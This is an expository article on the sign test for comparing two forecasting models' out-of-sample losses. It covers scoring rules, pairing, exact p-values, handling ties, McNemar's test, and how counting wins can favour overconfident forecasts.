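# The sign test for comparing two forecasting models on out-of-sample losses

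## Scoring two forecasting models on the same held-out cases

The sign test is a statistical test for paired measurements. To compare two forecasting models, an analyst scores both on the same cases, counts how often each scored better, and calculates whether a fair coin could plausibly have produced such a lopsided count. DelSole and Tippett (2016), in *Forecast Comparison Based on Random Walks*, rank the test among the most elegant ways of comparing forecasts. The counting is easy, but the analyst must first choose a score, a set of cases and a unit to count, which is harder.

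### Probabilistic forecasts and their losses

A probabilistic forecast gives probabilities for the possible outcomes instead of a single value. *Beyond Point Forecasts* (Besher, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for forecasting this way: hospital planners need to know how many patients might arrive in a bad week as well as in an average one, and flood engineers care mostly about rare events. For a yes-or-no event, the forecast is one number $p$, the probability that the event happens. For a quantity such as tomorrow's temperature, it is a distribution, which statisticians usually write as $F(x)$, the probability that the outcome is at most $x$.

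A loss is a number that scores one forecast against what happened, and lower is better. Write $y=1$ if the event happened and $y=0$ if it did not. The Brier score is the squared gap between forecast and outcome:

$$(p-y)^2.$$

The log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome:

$$-\log p \ \text{ if } y=1, \qquad -\log(1-p) \ \text{ if } y=0.$$

If a model forecasts rain with probability 0.8 and it rains, the forecast's Brier score is 0.04 and its log loss (with natural logarithms) is 0.22. If the day is dry, they are 0.64 and 1.61. A Brier score cannot exceed 1, but the log loss is infinite when a forecast gave probability zero to what then happened, as *A generalisation of the signal-to-noise ratio using proper scoring rules* (2025) points out. One such case makes a model's average log loss infinite, however good its other forecasts were.

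For numerical outcomes a common choice is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

$$\int \big(F(x)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le x\}\big)^2\,dx.$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{y\le x\}$ equals 1 when the outcome $y$ is at most $x$ and 0 otherwise. The integrand at each threshold $x$ is the Brier score for the event "the outcome is at most $x$", and the CRPS integrates this score over all thresholds. Suppose a forecast gives probability one third each to 10, 12 and 14 degrees, and the temperature reaches 13. The integrand is 1/9 between 10 and 12, 4/9 between 12 and 13, and 1/9 between 13 and 14, so the CRPS is 7/9, or about 0.78 degrees. A forecast that put all its probability on 12 degrees would have a CRPS of 1 degree, which is its absolute error.

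These three losses have a property that many plausible-looking ones lack. Suppose a forecaster believes that rain has probability $q$ but reports $p$. The expected Brier score is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q).$$

The forecaster can do nothing about $q(1-q)$, and the other term vanishes only at $p=q$, so honesty is the best policy. A proper scoring rule is a loss whose expected value is lowest when forecasters report the probabilities they believe. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, write the condition as $S(Q,Q)\le S(P,Q)$, where $S(P,Q)$ is the expected loss from reporting the distribution $P$ when the outcome follows $Q$. The rule is strictly proper if equality holds only for $P=Q$, and the Brier score, the log loss and the CRPS all qualify. (In the influential account by Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring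 Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, scores are rewards to maximise, so the inequality runs the other way.)

Lai, Gross and Shen (2011) note in *Evaluating Probability Forecasts* that the absolute error $|y-p|$ fails the condition. With $q=0.7$, its expected value is $0.7-0.4p$, so an honest report of 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.42, while a report of complete certainty has an expected loss of 0.30. Ranking forecasters by average absolute error would therefore reward them for exaggerating.

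Waghmare and Ziegel warn that different proper scoring rules can rank two imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so the analyst should pick the loss that fits the application. The choice does not affect a count of wins on yes-or-no events. Both the Brier score and the log loss fall as the probability on the actual outcome rises, so the model that gave that outcome the higher probability wins under either. With numerical outcomes, the choice of loss can change which model wins a case.

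### Out-of-sample evaluation

Fitting adapts a model to the noise in the data, so its loss on those data understates its loss on new cases. In a simulated example in *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment*, Lindgren (2026) fitted three regression models to 20 observations, then scored them and the true model behind the simulation on those 20 observations and on 2,000 fresh ones. The true model had the highest mean squared error of the four on the fitting data (1.430, against 1.189 to 1.248 for the others) but the lowest on the fresh data (6.684, against 6.990 to 8.291). All four errors were higher on the fresh data because those observations covered a wider and noisier range.

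The simplest remedy is a single split, in which the analyst sets some cases aside, fits both models on the rest, and scores each model on the cases set aside. This wastes data, since the test cases aren't used to fit the models, and with a small data set the result may depend on which cases happen to be set aside.

K-fold cross-validation makes fuller use of the data. The analyst divides the cases into $K$ parts, called folds, usually at random. With 100 cases and $K=5$, both models first train on folds 2 to 5 and forecast the 20 cases in fold 1. They then train afresh on folds 1, 3, 4 and 5 and forecast fold 2, and so on until they have forecast every fold. Each case then has one held-out loss from each model. But these losses come from five separately fitted versions of each model, and any two of the five training sets share 60 of their 80 cases, which makes the results of different folds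 dependent.

Random folds are a poor fit for data with a time order, because a model could then train on Thursday's data to forecast Wednesday. Instead, the analyst can fit both models on everything up to some date, forecast the next period, score the forecasts once the outcomes are in, then move the date forward and repeat. A simpler version uses a single cut-off date, as DelSole and Tippett did with seasonal forecasts of sea surface temperature in the equatorial Pacific. They estimated each model's error for each calendar month, averaged over 1982 to 1998, and subtracted it from the later forecasts. They began the comparison with forecasts that started in January 1999. A correction based on later years would have used information unavailable to a real-time forecaster.

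Later steps cannot correct mistakes made at this stage. Mason (2008) points out that confidence intervals cannot reveal bias from a design that was not truly out of sample, and the same is true of a p-value.

### Why pairing matters

Call the models A and B. On case $i$ the loss difference is

$$d_i=L_{B,i}-L_{A,i},$$

the loss of B minus the loss of A, so a positive value is a win for A. Both losses must come from the same case. Gneiting and Raftery observe that weather is much more predictable in some places and seasons than in others, so that average scores from different sets of situations mix the skill of the forecaster with the difficulty of the task.

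Subtracting case by case removes much of that difficulty. Williams (2026), in *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models*, works this out for squared error. Let $f_A$ and $f_B$ be the two forecasts of a numerical outcome $y$ whose true mean is $\mu$. Each squared error contains the term $(y-\mu)^2$, the noise that no forecast could have removed. In the difference it cancels:

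$$(f_B-y)^2-(f_A-y)^2=(f_B-\mu)^2-(f_A-\mu)^2+2(f_A-f_B)(y-\mu).$$

The last term still contains some noise, but the noise is smaller when the two forecasts are closer together, because it then affects both models' losses almost equally.

The general formula holds for any loss with a finite variance. If the two losses have standard deviations $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ and correlation $\rho$ across cases, then

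$$\operatorname{Var}(L_B-L_A)=\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B.$$

When both standard deviations equal $\sigma$, this is $2(1-\rho)\sigma^2$. Any positive correlation makes the difference less variable than it would be for independent losses, and once $\rho$ passes one half the difference varies less than either loss alone. Here are five invented cases with Brier scores:

| Case | Loss of A | Loss of B | Loss difference |
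|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.18 | −0.02 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| Mean | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Standard deviation | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.054 |

Case 3 was hard for both models and case 4 fairly easy for both; the correlation between the two columns of losses is 0.99. The standard error of the mean difference (its typical sampling error) is $0.054/\sqrt5$, or about 0.024, and the observed gap of 0.06 is two and a half times as large. An analyst who ignored the pairing and treated the columns as independent samples would get a standard error of 0.21, and the same gap would be too small to distinguish from sampling error.

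Real correlations are often weaker. Jolliffe and Ebert, in *How do I know whether one forecast system performs significantly better*, consider 59 days of temperature forecasts from two models whose mean absolute errors differ by 0.9 degrees, with $\sigma=2.4$ and $\rho=0.2$. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is $0.9 \pm 0.77$ degrees, which excludes zero. Yet the separate intervals for the two models, 3.21 to 4.39 and 2.26 to 3.54, overlap, and a reader who relied on that overlap would have missed the difference. Most of the improvement comes from using one interval for the difference instead of comparing two separate intervals. Pairing contributes only part of it at this low correlation, since with $\rho=0$ the half-width would be 0.87, still just under 0.9.

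### Tests, and the cost of assuming independence

A null hypothesis is a precise statement of "no difference" to be tested, such as that the mean loss difference is zero or, for the sign test, that each model has an even chance of winning a new case. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis were true. It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. An analyst who rejects the null hypothesis whenever the p-value is below 0.05 intends to accept a 5% risk of rejecting it when it is true.

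The size of a test is how often it rejects a true null hypothesis, which may differ from the intended 5% if one of its assumptions is wrong. Power is how often the test rejects the null hypothesis when it is false in a specified way, for example when A's true win rate is 60%.

Many forecasters used to compare models with tests that assume two independent samples. In *Comparing Forecast Skill* (2014), DelSole and Tippett showed that when both models are scored against the same observations, their skill estimates are correlated, which biases these tests towards finding no difference. The size of the bias depends on quantities that analysts can estimate from the data, including the sample size and the correlation between the forecasts and their errors. The bias is substantial for typical seasonal forecasts. In the lecture slides *Recent Developments in Forecast Quality Assessment* (2018), DelSole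 concluded that some real improvements to models may have gone unnoticed.

Siegert, Bellprat and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Improvements in Forecast Correlation Skill*, measured how much power a test loses when it ignores the correlation between two sets of forecasts. They defined skill as the correlation between forecasts and observations and compared two versions of a climate model over 17 summers. In western Africa, the version with realistic initial land conditions reached 0.75 and the other 0.69, while the two sets of forecasts had a correlation of 0.98 with each other. A test that assumed independence gave a p-value of 0.37, and one that allowed for the correlation gave 0.026. Siegert and colleagues then simulated 100,000 data sets in which those correlations were the true ones. The test that allowed for the correlation detected the improvement in 54% of them, and the independence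 test in none. When they simulated equally skilful, strongly correlated forecasts, the independence test rejected far less often than the nominal 5%, because of the same defect that left it with no power to detect the improvement.

The 2014 paper lists the sign test among four suitable replacements. The test is suitable because the analyst decides which model wins each case from the difference between their losses on it. The difficulty the models share cancels out in that difference, so the analyst doesn't have to estimate a correlation.

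### What counts as one win

So far, a win has meant a lower loss on a single case. Counting wins by case suits a comparison of two fitted models that someone intends to use as they are. It requires a loss that can be computed for each case, such as the Brier score. A correlation between forecasts and observations won't work because it can only be computed over a whole series.

A row of data is not always a sensible case on which to compare models. Williams compares classifiers that judged, second by second, whether a mouse was observable in a video. The test set has 20,343 seconds, but they come from only 176 combinations of mouse and video clip, and neighbouring seconds are very similar. Williams therefore averages the scores within each combination and uses the 176 averages as observations.

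An analyst can also average each model's loss over each fold and count the fold as a win for the model with the lower average. Five-fold cross-validation then gives the sign test only five observations, even if the folds contain thousands of cases. Because the analyst retrains both models for every fold, the test compares two ways of building a model more than it compares two finished models.

The largest unit is a whole data set, which counts as one win for the model that does better on it overall. This unit suits the question of which method tends to do better across a range of tasks. In another of Williams's examples, a graph neural network and a large language model pick out the naturally occurring sentence from a pair that mixes languages. The language model is more accurate on seven of the 11 language combinations, and the graph network on the other four. Among all the sentence pairs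 that only one model got right, the language model got 1,536 and the graph network 1,428. The same forecasts therefore give the language model 64% of the wins by data set and 52% by sentence pair.

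## How the sign test is computed

Once the analyst has chosen a loss and a unit to count, the sign test needs only the sign of each loss difference. Take twelve invented loss differences:

$$0.02,\ 0.03,\ 0.05,\ 0.04,\ 0.06,\ 0.01,\ 0.03,\ 0.02,\ 0.05,\ 0.04,\ -0.50,\ -0.30.$$

A wins the first ten cases, where the difference is positive, and B wins the last two. Analysts usually drop any case where the difference is exactly zero, but there are none here. The test uses the number of cases that remain, $n$, and the number of those that A wins, $K$. Here $n=12$ and $K=10$.

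### The exact p-value

Under the null hypothesis, each model has an even chance of winning each case. If the cases are also independent, all $2^n$ possible sequences of wins and losses are equally likely. The number of sequences with exactly $k$ wins for A is $\binom{n}{k}=n!/(k!(n-k)!)$, which gives the binomial distribution with probability one half:

$$P(K=k)=\binom{n}{k}\frac{1}{2^n}.$$

Twelve cases have 4,096 possible sequences of winners. A wins exactly ten cases in 66 of these sequences, eleven cases in 12 sequences and all twelve cases in one, so 79 sequences are at least as favourable to A as the observed result. The one-sided p-value is 79/4096, or about 0.019. This is the right p-value to report if the analyst decided before seeing any results to test only whether A is better.

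Most analysts would have been just as ready to declare B the winner. They must also count the 79 sequences in which B wins ten or more, and the two-sided p-value is 158/4096, or about 0.039. In general it is

$$p=\min\left(1,\ 2\sum_{k=\max(K,\,n-K)}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\frac{1}{2^n}\right).$$

Doubling one tail works because the distribution for a fair coin is symmetric. The cap at 1 matters only when both models have the same number of wins, since doubling then counts the middle term twice.

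The analyst rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level. The sign test does not use the sizes of the differences. The paired t-test and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test both do, and neither rejects at 5% on the same numbers.

### The normal approximation

When $n$ is large, the binomial distribution is close to a normal distribution with mean $n/2$ and standard deviation $\sqrt n/2$. The analyst can then calculate

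$$z=\frac{|K-n/2|-\tfrac12}{\sqrt n/2}$$

and look up the two-sided p-value in a normal table. The $\tfrac12$ in the numerator is the continuity correction. Wins come in whole numbers, while the normal curve is continuous, so "ten or more wins" corresponds to the area under the curve beyond 9.5.

For the twelve cases, $z=3.5/1.73=2.02$ and the p-value is 0.043, close to the exact 0.039. Without the correction, $z$ would be 2.31 and the p-value 0.021, about half the exact value. The correction matters just as much in an example from McGill University's *The sign test*, with eight positive differences out of ten. The exact p-value is 0.109. The corrected $z$ of 1.58 gives 0.114, but the uncorrected 1.90 gives 0.058, just above the 5% level. DelSole and Tippett tabulated critical counts for every sample size from 1 to 60, and the corrected approximation differed from the exact calculation for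 only two.

DelSole and Tippett also recommend plotting the count as a random walk. The line goes up one step when A wins and down one step when B wins, so after $n$ cases it stands at $2K-n$. Under the null hypothesis, it lies within about $\pm1.96\sqrt n$ with 95% probability. In the example, the walk climbs to 10 and falls back to 8, still outside the limits of $\pm6.8$. Unlike the total, the plot shows when each model won.

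These limits leave out the continuity correction, which in short series can change whether a difference is significant. The Python package xskillscore compares the walk with these limits after every case. In its documentation's example, the first significant difference appears at the 16th case, when one forecast has 12 wins and the other 4. The walk is then at 8, just beyond $1.96\sqrt{16}=7.84$. But the exact two-sided p-value for 12 wins out of 16 is 0.077, which is not significant at the 5% level.

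The limits also assume that the analyst fixed the number of cases in advance. Someone who watches the walk and stops as soon as it crosses a limit will reject a true null hypothesis more than 5% of the time, because the walk has had many chances to cross.

### An exact interval for the win probability

A p-value of 0.039 gives no idea of how often A would win in future. The observed share is 10/12, or 83%, and a confidence interval shows how far the true win probability $w$ could plausibly be from that. The exact interval (statisticians call it the Clopper-Pearson interval) comes from running the binomial calculation with values of $w$ other than one half. Its lower limit is the value at which A would win $K$ or more cases only 2.5% of the time:

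$$\sum_{k=K}^{n}\binom{n}{k}w^k(1-w)^{n-k}=0.025.$$

The upper limit is the win probability at which A would win $K$ or fewer cases only 2.5% of the time. For 10 wins out of 12, the 95% interval runs from 0.516 to 0.979. It excludes one half, as it must when the two-sided p-value is below 0.05. But twelve cases are too few to tell whether A would win barely more than half of future cases or nearly all of them. For 8 wins out of 10, the interval runs from 0.444 to 0.975, which includes one half, so the two models may be equally likely to win.

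### How many wins a small sample needs

The two-sided p-value is smallest when one model wins every case, and it then equals $2/2^n$. With five cases this is 0.0625, so an analyst who runs five-fold cross-validation and counts wins by fold cannot reach significance at the two-sided 5% level, however large A's advantage in every fold. The one-sided p-value for five wins out of five is 0.031, but the analyst must have chosen the direction beforehand to use it. To reach the two-sided 5% level, a model must win all six of six cases, or at least nine of ten.

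| Cases without ties | Wins needed for two-sided 5% | p-value at that count | p-value with one win fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | impossible | – | – |
| 6 | 6 | 0.031 | 0.219 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.008 | 0.070 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.021 | 0.109 |
| 12 | 10 | 0.039 | 0.146 |
| 20 | 15 | 0.041 | 0.115 |
| 50 | 33 | 0.033 | 0.065 |
| 100 | 61 | 0.035 | 0.057 |
| 1,000 | 532 | 0.046 | 0.054 |

The third column also gives the actual size of the test. With ten cases, an analyst who rejects when either model wins nine or more will reject a true null hypothesis 2.1% of the time. Lowering the cutoff to eight wins would raise that to 10.9%, and no cutoff gives a rate in between. The sign test is therefore usually stricter than its nominal 5% level, which reduces its power in small samples. With five cases, the test can never reject at the 5% level, so its size and power are both zero.

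Published tables of critical counts need careful reading. DelSole and Tippett list the smallest count at which the test does *not* reject. Their entry for 12 cases is 3, so the analyst rejects when the losing model has two wins or fewer. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, lists the number of wins needed, but some entries are too lenient. The table treats 5 wins out of 5 and 11 out of 14 as significant at a two-sided 5% level, although the exact p-values are 0.0625 and 0.057. Most of its entries match the normal approximation without the continuity correction, which probably explains the discrepancy. A computer can calculate the exact sum almost instantly, so there is little reason to rely on a table.

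### What to do with ties

Two models tie on a case when their losses are exactly equal. This rarely happens with a continuous loss at full precision unless both models made the same forecast. Rounding the losses creates more ties, and a loss that can take only a few values produces many.

Demšar gives a convenient example in a comparison of two versions of C4.5, a program that builds decision trees. One version used a fixed setting for the minimum number of examples in a leaf, and the other tuned it. Over 14 data sets the tuned version did better on ten and worse on two, with two ties. Dropping the ties leaves 10 wins out of 12, the same count as in the twelve numbers above. Demšar objects that ties support the null hypothesis and should stay in, divided equally between the two sides. If their number is odd, the analyst discards one. A third option is to toss a coin for each tie. The choice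 decides whether the result is significant:

| Treatment of the two ties | Wins for the tuned version | Exact two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 10 of 12 | 0.039 |
| Split them evenly | 11 of 14 | 0.057 |
| Toss a coin for each | 10, 11 or 12 of 14 | 0.180, 0.057 or 0.013 |

Splitting ties evenly makes the test too strict. The binomial distribution for 14 cases is correct only if all 14 outcomes vary like coin tosses, but the two split ties together always add one win to each model. Under the null hypothesis, the variance of the count is therefore 12/4, while the test uses 14/4. The problem grows with the number of ties.

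Coin tosses restore the variance that the binomial distribution assumes, so the test keeps its proper size. But they also add noise unrelated to the forecasts, which lowers the test's power, and two analysts can reach different conclusions from the same data because their tosses differ. In the example, the tuned version's advantage is significant only if both tosses favor it, which happens a quarter of the time.

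For a one-sided test, the teaching text *The sign test for paired data* describes a stricter rule, which counts every tie against the model under test. The tuned version would then have 10 wins out of 14 and a p-value of 0.090, compared with 0.019 if the ties are dropped.

Statisticians have not found a way of handling ties that is best for every purpose. Krauth (1973), in *An Asymptotic UMP Sign Test in the Presence of Ties*, argued that a one-sided test that takes ties into account is uniformly most powerful in large samples, meaning that no test of the same size has more power against any alternative. Irle and Klosener (1980), in *Note on the Sign Test in the Presence of Ties*, corrected one of Krauth's results and showed that no uniformly most powerful sign test exists for certain hypotheses. Emerson and Simon (1979), in *Another Look at the Sign Test When Ties are Present*, warn that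 some ways of handling ties can produce unusual confidence intervals.

Ties favour neither model, so dropping them is the sensible default when the null hypothesis is that each model is equally likely to win any case that isn't tied. Under this hypothesis, the remaining cases are like fair coin tosses given the number of ties, so the binomial calculation is exact.

Dropping ties hides how often the models differ. Raschka (2018), in *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning*, describes two classifiers tested on 10,000 cases. Both are right on 9,959 cases and both are wrong on 29. Only the first is right on 11, and only the second is right on one, so their accuracies are 99.7% and 99.6%. With right-or-wrong scoring, 9,988 cases are ties and are dropped. The first classifier wins 11 of the remaining twelve, which gives a p-value of 0.006, the same as if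 the test set had contained only those twelve cases.

Splitting the ties evenly would instead understate the evidence here. The first classifier would have 5,005 wins out of 10,000 and a p-value of about 0.93, even though it won 11 of the 12 cases that separate the two. It is better to drop the ties and report their number alongside the wins, losses and average loss difference. Readers can then see that the first classifier is very probably more accurate, but only by about one case in a thousand.

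### Right-or-wrong loss and McNemar's test

McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947 for paired yes-or-no data, is the usual test for Raschka's example. Right-or-wrong loss is 0 for a right forecast and 1 for a wrong one, so the loss difference is 1 when only A is right, −1 when only B is right, and 0 otherwise. Let $b$ be the number of cases on which only A is right and $c$ the number on which only B is right. McNemar's null hypothesis is that these two kinds of case are equally probable. The exact version compares $b$ with a binomial distribution for $b+c$ tosses of a fair coin, so it is the sign test with $K=b$, $n=b+c$ and the ties dropped.

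The better-known version of McNemar's test uses

$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c},$$

which the analyst compares with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. This is the square of the sign test's $z$ without the continuity correction. A year after McNemar, Allen Edwards proposed replacing the numerator with $(|b-c|-1)^2$, which gives the square of the corrected $z$.

Raschka sets the first pair of classifiers beside a second pair with the same accuracies:

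| | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 9,959 | 9,945 |
| Only A right | 11 | 25 |
| Only B right | 1 | 15 |
| Both wrong | 29 | 15 |
| Exact p-value | 0.006 | 0.154 |
| Chi-squared p-value, uncorrected | 0.004 | 0.114 |
| Chi-squared p-value, corrected | 0.009 | 0.155 |

In both pairs, A is right on ten more cases than B. That margin is large when the models disagree on 12 cases but unremarkable when they disagree on 40, and the two accuracies alone don't show how often they disagree. Raschka recommends the exact test when $b$ and $c$ are small. The first column shows why, since the uncorrected approximation gives too small a p-value there and the corrected one gives too large a p-value.

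Briggs and Ruppert (2003), in *Assessing the Skill of Yes/No Forecasts for Markov Observations*, derived a related test for forecasts of rain and other yes-or-no events. It measures how much better two unequal probabilities fit the data than two equal ones. The counts of cases where both forecasts were right, or both wrong, cancel out of the formula, so the rule of ignoring ties also follows from a model of all four outcomes.

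An analyst with probabilistic forecasts should not convert them to right-or-wrong answers just to use McNemar's test, because this usually creates far more ties and so leaves fewer cases to count. For example, if model A gave rain a probability of 0.9, model B gave it 0.6 and it rained, both forecasts are right at a threshold of one half and the case is a tie, but A has the lower loss under the Brier score.

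### Where the test came from

The calculation dates back to John Arbuthnot's *An Argument for Divine Providence* (1710), which compared the numbers of boys and girls christened in London in each of the 82 years from 1629 to 1710. Boys outnumbered girls every year. If each year had an independent one-half chance of a male majority, the probability of this result would be $(1/2)^{82}$, or about 1 in $4.8\times10^{24}$. Arbuthnot also considered ties. Because a year could have equal numbers, the chance of a male majority was slightly below one half, so the probability of 82 male majorities was even smaller than this figure, which strengthened his argument.

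The Royal Society heard Arbuthnot's paper on 19 April 1711, although the journal volume is dated 1710. Arbuthnot concluded that "it is Art, not Chance, that governs", which goes well beyond what the test shows. The figures rule out an even chance each year, but a natural tendency for slightly more boys to be born would produce the same record. Campbell notes in *Arbuthnot and the Human Sex Ratio* that scholars often cite the paper as the first in inferential statistics, but that some of its other conclusions don't follow from the data.

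Forecasters began using the test much later. Flores (1986), in *Use of the sign test to supplement the percentage better statistic*, paired it with a measure they already used, the percentage of cases in which one method beats another. Diebold and Mariano (1994; journal version 1995), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy*, proposed the form forecasters now use, which applies the test to loss differences and so works with whatever loss suits the application. Their paper is better known for a test of the mean loss difference that relies on large samples. Diebold and Lopez (1995), in *Forecast Evaluation and Combination*, present the sign test as a complement to that test, because its p-values are exact at any sample size and forecasters sometimes have only a short track record to work with.

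## What a majority of wins shows

The sign test's p-values are exact at any sample size, but only for the hypothesis that each model is equally likely to win a case. Two models can satisfy that hypothesis and have very different average losses, or have the same average loss while one of them wins most of the cases. An analyst who finds a significant majority still has to decide whether a majority of wins is the right criterion for comparing the models.

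### The null hypothesis

The win probability is the chance that A has the lower loss on a new case, ties set aside:

$$w=\frac{P(d>0)}{P(d>0)+P(d<0)}.$$

After the analyst drops any ties, the test's null hypothesis is $w=\tfrac12$. If ties never happen, this is equivalent to a median loss difference of zero. With many ties, the median can be zero even when $w$ is far from one half. Raschka's first pair of classifiers tied on almost every case, so their median loss difference was zero, yet one won 11 of the 12 other cases.

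A median loss difference of zero is not the same as equal median losses, as Diebold and Lopez point out. Suppose calm, showery and stormy days are equally common. Model A's temperature forecasts are wrong by 1, 2 and 3 degrees on these days, and model B's by 2, 3 and 1. Both models have errors of 1, 2 and 3 degrees equally often, so each has a median and mean loss of 2 degrees. But the loss differences, B minus A, are 1, 1 and −2, so A wins on two days out of three. On 100 days drawn at random, the sign test would reject its null hypothesis about 90% of the time. The rejection would be correct, since A does win more often, but it would be wrong to infer that A has the lower average error.

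If the loss differences are symmetric, meaning that they are as likely to lie a given distance above some centre as the same distance below it, their median equals that centre, and so does their mean if it exists. A test of one is then a test of the other. Diebold and Lopez give the example of two losses whose distributions are the same except for a shift. This guarantees symmetry if the losses are independent, but losses on the same case usually aren't. In the example of the calm, showery and stormy days, the two models' losses have identical distributions, but the differences are still asymmetric. Differences between paired losses are symmetric if, once the shift is removed, swapping the two models' losses leaves their joint distribution unchanged.

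### An overconfident model that wins 90% of the time

Lopsided differences are normal when one model is more confident than the other. Take an event that happens with probability 0.9. Model B forecasts 0.9, which is exactly right, and model A forecasts 0.99. Under log loss the possible results are:

| Outcome | Probability | Loss of A | Loss of B | Loss difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 0.9 | 0.010 | 0.105 | 0.095 |
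| Event does not happen | 0.1 | 4.605 | 2.303 | −2.303 |
| Expected value | | 0.470 | 0.325 | −0.144 |

A wins 90% of cases by 0.095 and loses 10% of them by 2.303. On average its loss is higher by about 0.144.

With 20 independent cases of this kind, a model needs at least 15 wins for significance at the two-sided 5% level, and A reaches that number 98.9% of the time. Comparing average losses correctly favours B far more often than the sign test does. A single case in which the event does not happen makes A's average worse than B's, so A has the lower average only if the event happens all 20 times, which has a probability of 12%. With more data, the sign test becomes even more likely to favour A.

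The problem is counting wins, not the log loss, which is proper. Propriety concerns the *expected* loss, and counting wins discards the loss sizes needed to compute it. Under the Brier score, A would win the same 90% of cases by 0.0099 each and lose the rest by 0.1701 each, so its expected loss would again be higher, by 0.0081.

Any forecast above 0.9, from 0.91 to 1, would beat B in 90% of these cases. When an event is more likely than not, the higher of two fixed forecasts wins in most cases. This isn't a problem if the higher forecast is also closer to the true probability, as when two models forecast 0.9 and 0.6 for an event with a probability of 0.9. But we can't tell from the number of wins alone whether the higher forecast is justified or exaggerated.

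The same problem is more extreme for prediction intervals. Forecasters usually score a $1-\alpha$ interval by its width plus a penalty of $2/\alpha$ times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. Coelho (2026), in *Comparing tail forecasts*, points out that when the outcome falls inside both intervals, the difference in score is just the difference in width, which is known in advance. If one interval lies inside the other, the narrower one therefore wins whenever it contains the outcome. Suppose the outcome has a standard normal distribution and models A and B each produce a 99% interval. B's interval is correct, from −2.58 to 2.58, and A's runs from −2 to 2. A wins 95.5% of cases, but its expected score is 7.40 against B's 5.78 (lower is better).

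Comparing averages does not fully solve this when misses are scarce, because a short sample may contain too few of the cases in which the narrower interval has the larger loss. Coelho examined 250-day comparisons of financial risk forecasts for seven stock indices, using the Diebold-Mariano test of the mean loss difference. Of the significant results that favoured the less cautious model, 18.4% contradicted the ranking on the remaining days, compared with 6.9% of those that favoured the more cautious model.

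### Contests that reward exaggeration

Researchers have studied the same distortion in forecasting competitions that give a prize only to the best-scoring entrant. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) models forecasters who want to beat a rival as well as score well themselves. Such forecasters should typically exaggerate their probabilities towards zero or one, even though the scoring rule is proper.

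In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) show how a forecaster can improve their chance of winning by misreporting their beliefs. In their example, one forecaster believes an event has probability 0.8 and another believes it has probability 0.9. If both report honestly, the first wins only when the event does not happen, which that forecaster thinks is 20% likely. If the first instead reports anything above 0.9, they win whenever the event happens, which they think is 80% likely. The winner of Kaggle's 2017 contest to predict college basketball results used similar reasoning, modelling the other entrants' likely submissions as well as the games, then searching for the entry with the best chance of a prize.

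In a contest over a single event, even a perfectly informed forecaster may misreport the probability. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, consider one forecaster who knows the event's true probability and a rival who knows only that this probability is as likely to be high as low. If the true probability is 0.1, the informed forecaster reports zero in equilibrium. The rival reports zero or one with equal probability, and the informed forecaster wins 70% of the time.

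Most competitions add up scores over many events. Monroe and colleagues show that honesty is not always the best policy in these competitions, although forecasters have long assumed that it is. The leader is now tempted to hedge. Suppose one forecaster knows that each event has a 90% chance and the rivals report roughly 50%. With at least 32 events, the leader has a better chance of winning by reporting 70% throughout than by reporting anything close to 90%. The milder report lowers the leader's expected score but makes it less variable, which protects the lead. Two contestants will report approximately honestly if each believes they could win and is sufficiently uncertain about the rival and the outcomes.

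Counting wins case by case differs from adding up scores because it makes each case a separate one-event contest. Exaggerating forecasts therefore gains wins against an honest rival, however many cases there are. A fitted model has no incentives, but a developer who keeps whichever version wins more cases will tend to select versions that exaggerate.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no deterministic rule for picking a winner can always make honesty strictly the best strategy. Their remedy is a lottery for each event in which a better score buys a better chance. With two forecasters and the Brier score, A wins the lottery for a case with probability

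$$\frac{1+d}{2},$$

where $d$ is the loss difference. When the event in the earlier example happens, A's chance is 0.505 instead of 1, and when it doesn't, A's chance is 0.415 instead of 0. Overall A wins 49.6% of the lotteries, and the more accurate model comes out slightly ahead. For independent events, Witkowski and colleagues give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries, and the chance that this is the most accurate forecaster approaches certainty as the number of events grows. Counting wins is therefore compatible with finding the better forecaster, provided that the size of the loss difference affects who wins each case.

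### The case for counting wins

Some users want whichever forecast is closer to the outcome more often. If a client pays a fixed fee each day to whichever of two forecasters was closer, each forecaster's income depends only on the number of wins, not on the margins.

Statisticians have argued about this aim since 1937, when E. J. G. Pitman proposed comparing two estimators by the probability that one is closer to the true value. Liu and Zhou (2026), in *Pitman closest equivariant estimators under multivariate scale and location–scale models*, set out the general version, which replaces distance with any loss and so has the same form as the win probability. This criterion and average loss can favor different estimators even in routine problems. Yatracos (2011), in *Pitman's closeness criterion and shrinkage estimates of the variance and the S.D.*, compares two estimates of the variance of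 a normal distribution from $n$ observations. Both add up the squared deviations from the sample mean, but one divides the sum by $n$ and the other by $n+1$. Dividing by $n+1$ gives the lower mean squared error whatever the true variance. But with five observations it reduces that error by only 7%, and its estimate is farther from the truth than the other in 76% of samples. With 50 observations it is farther in 59%.

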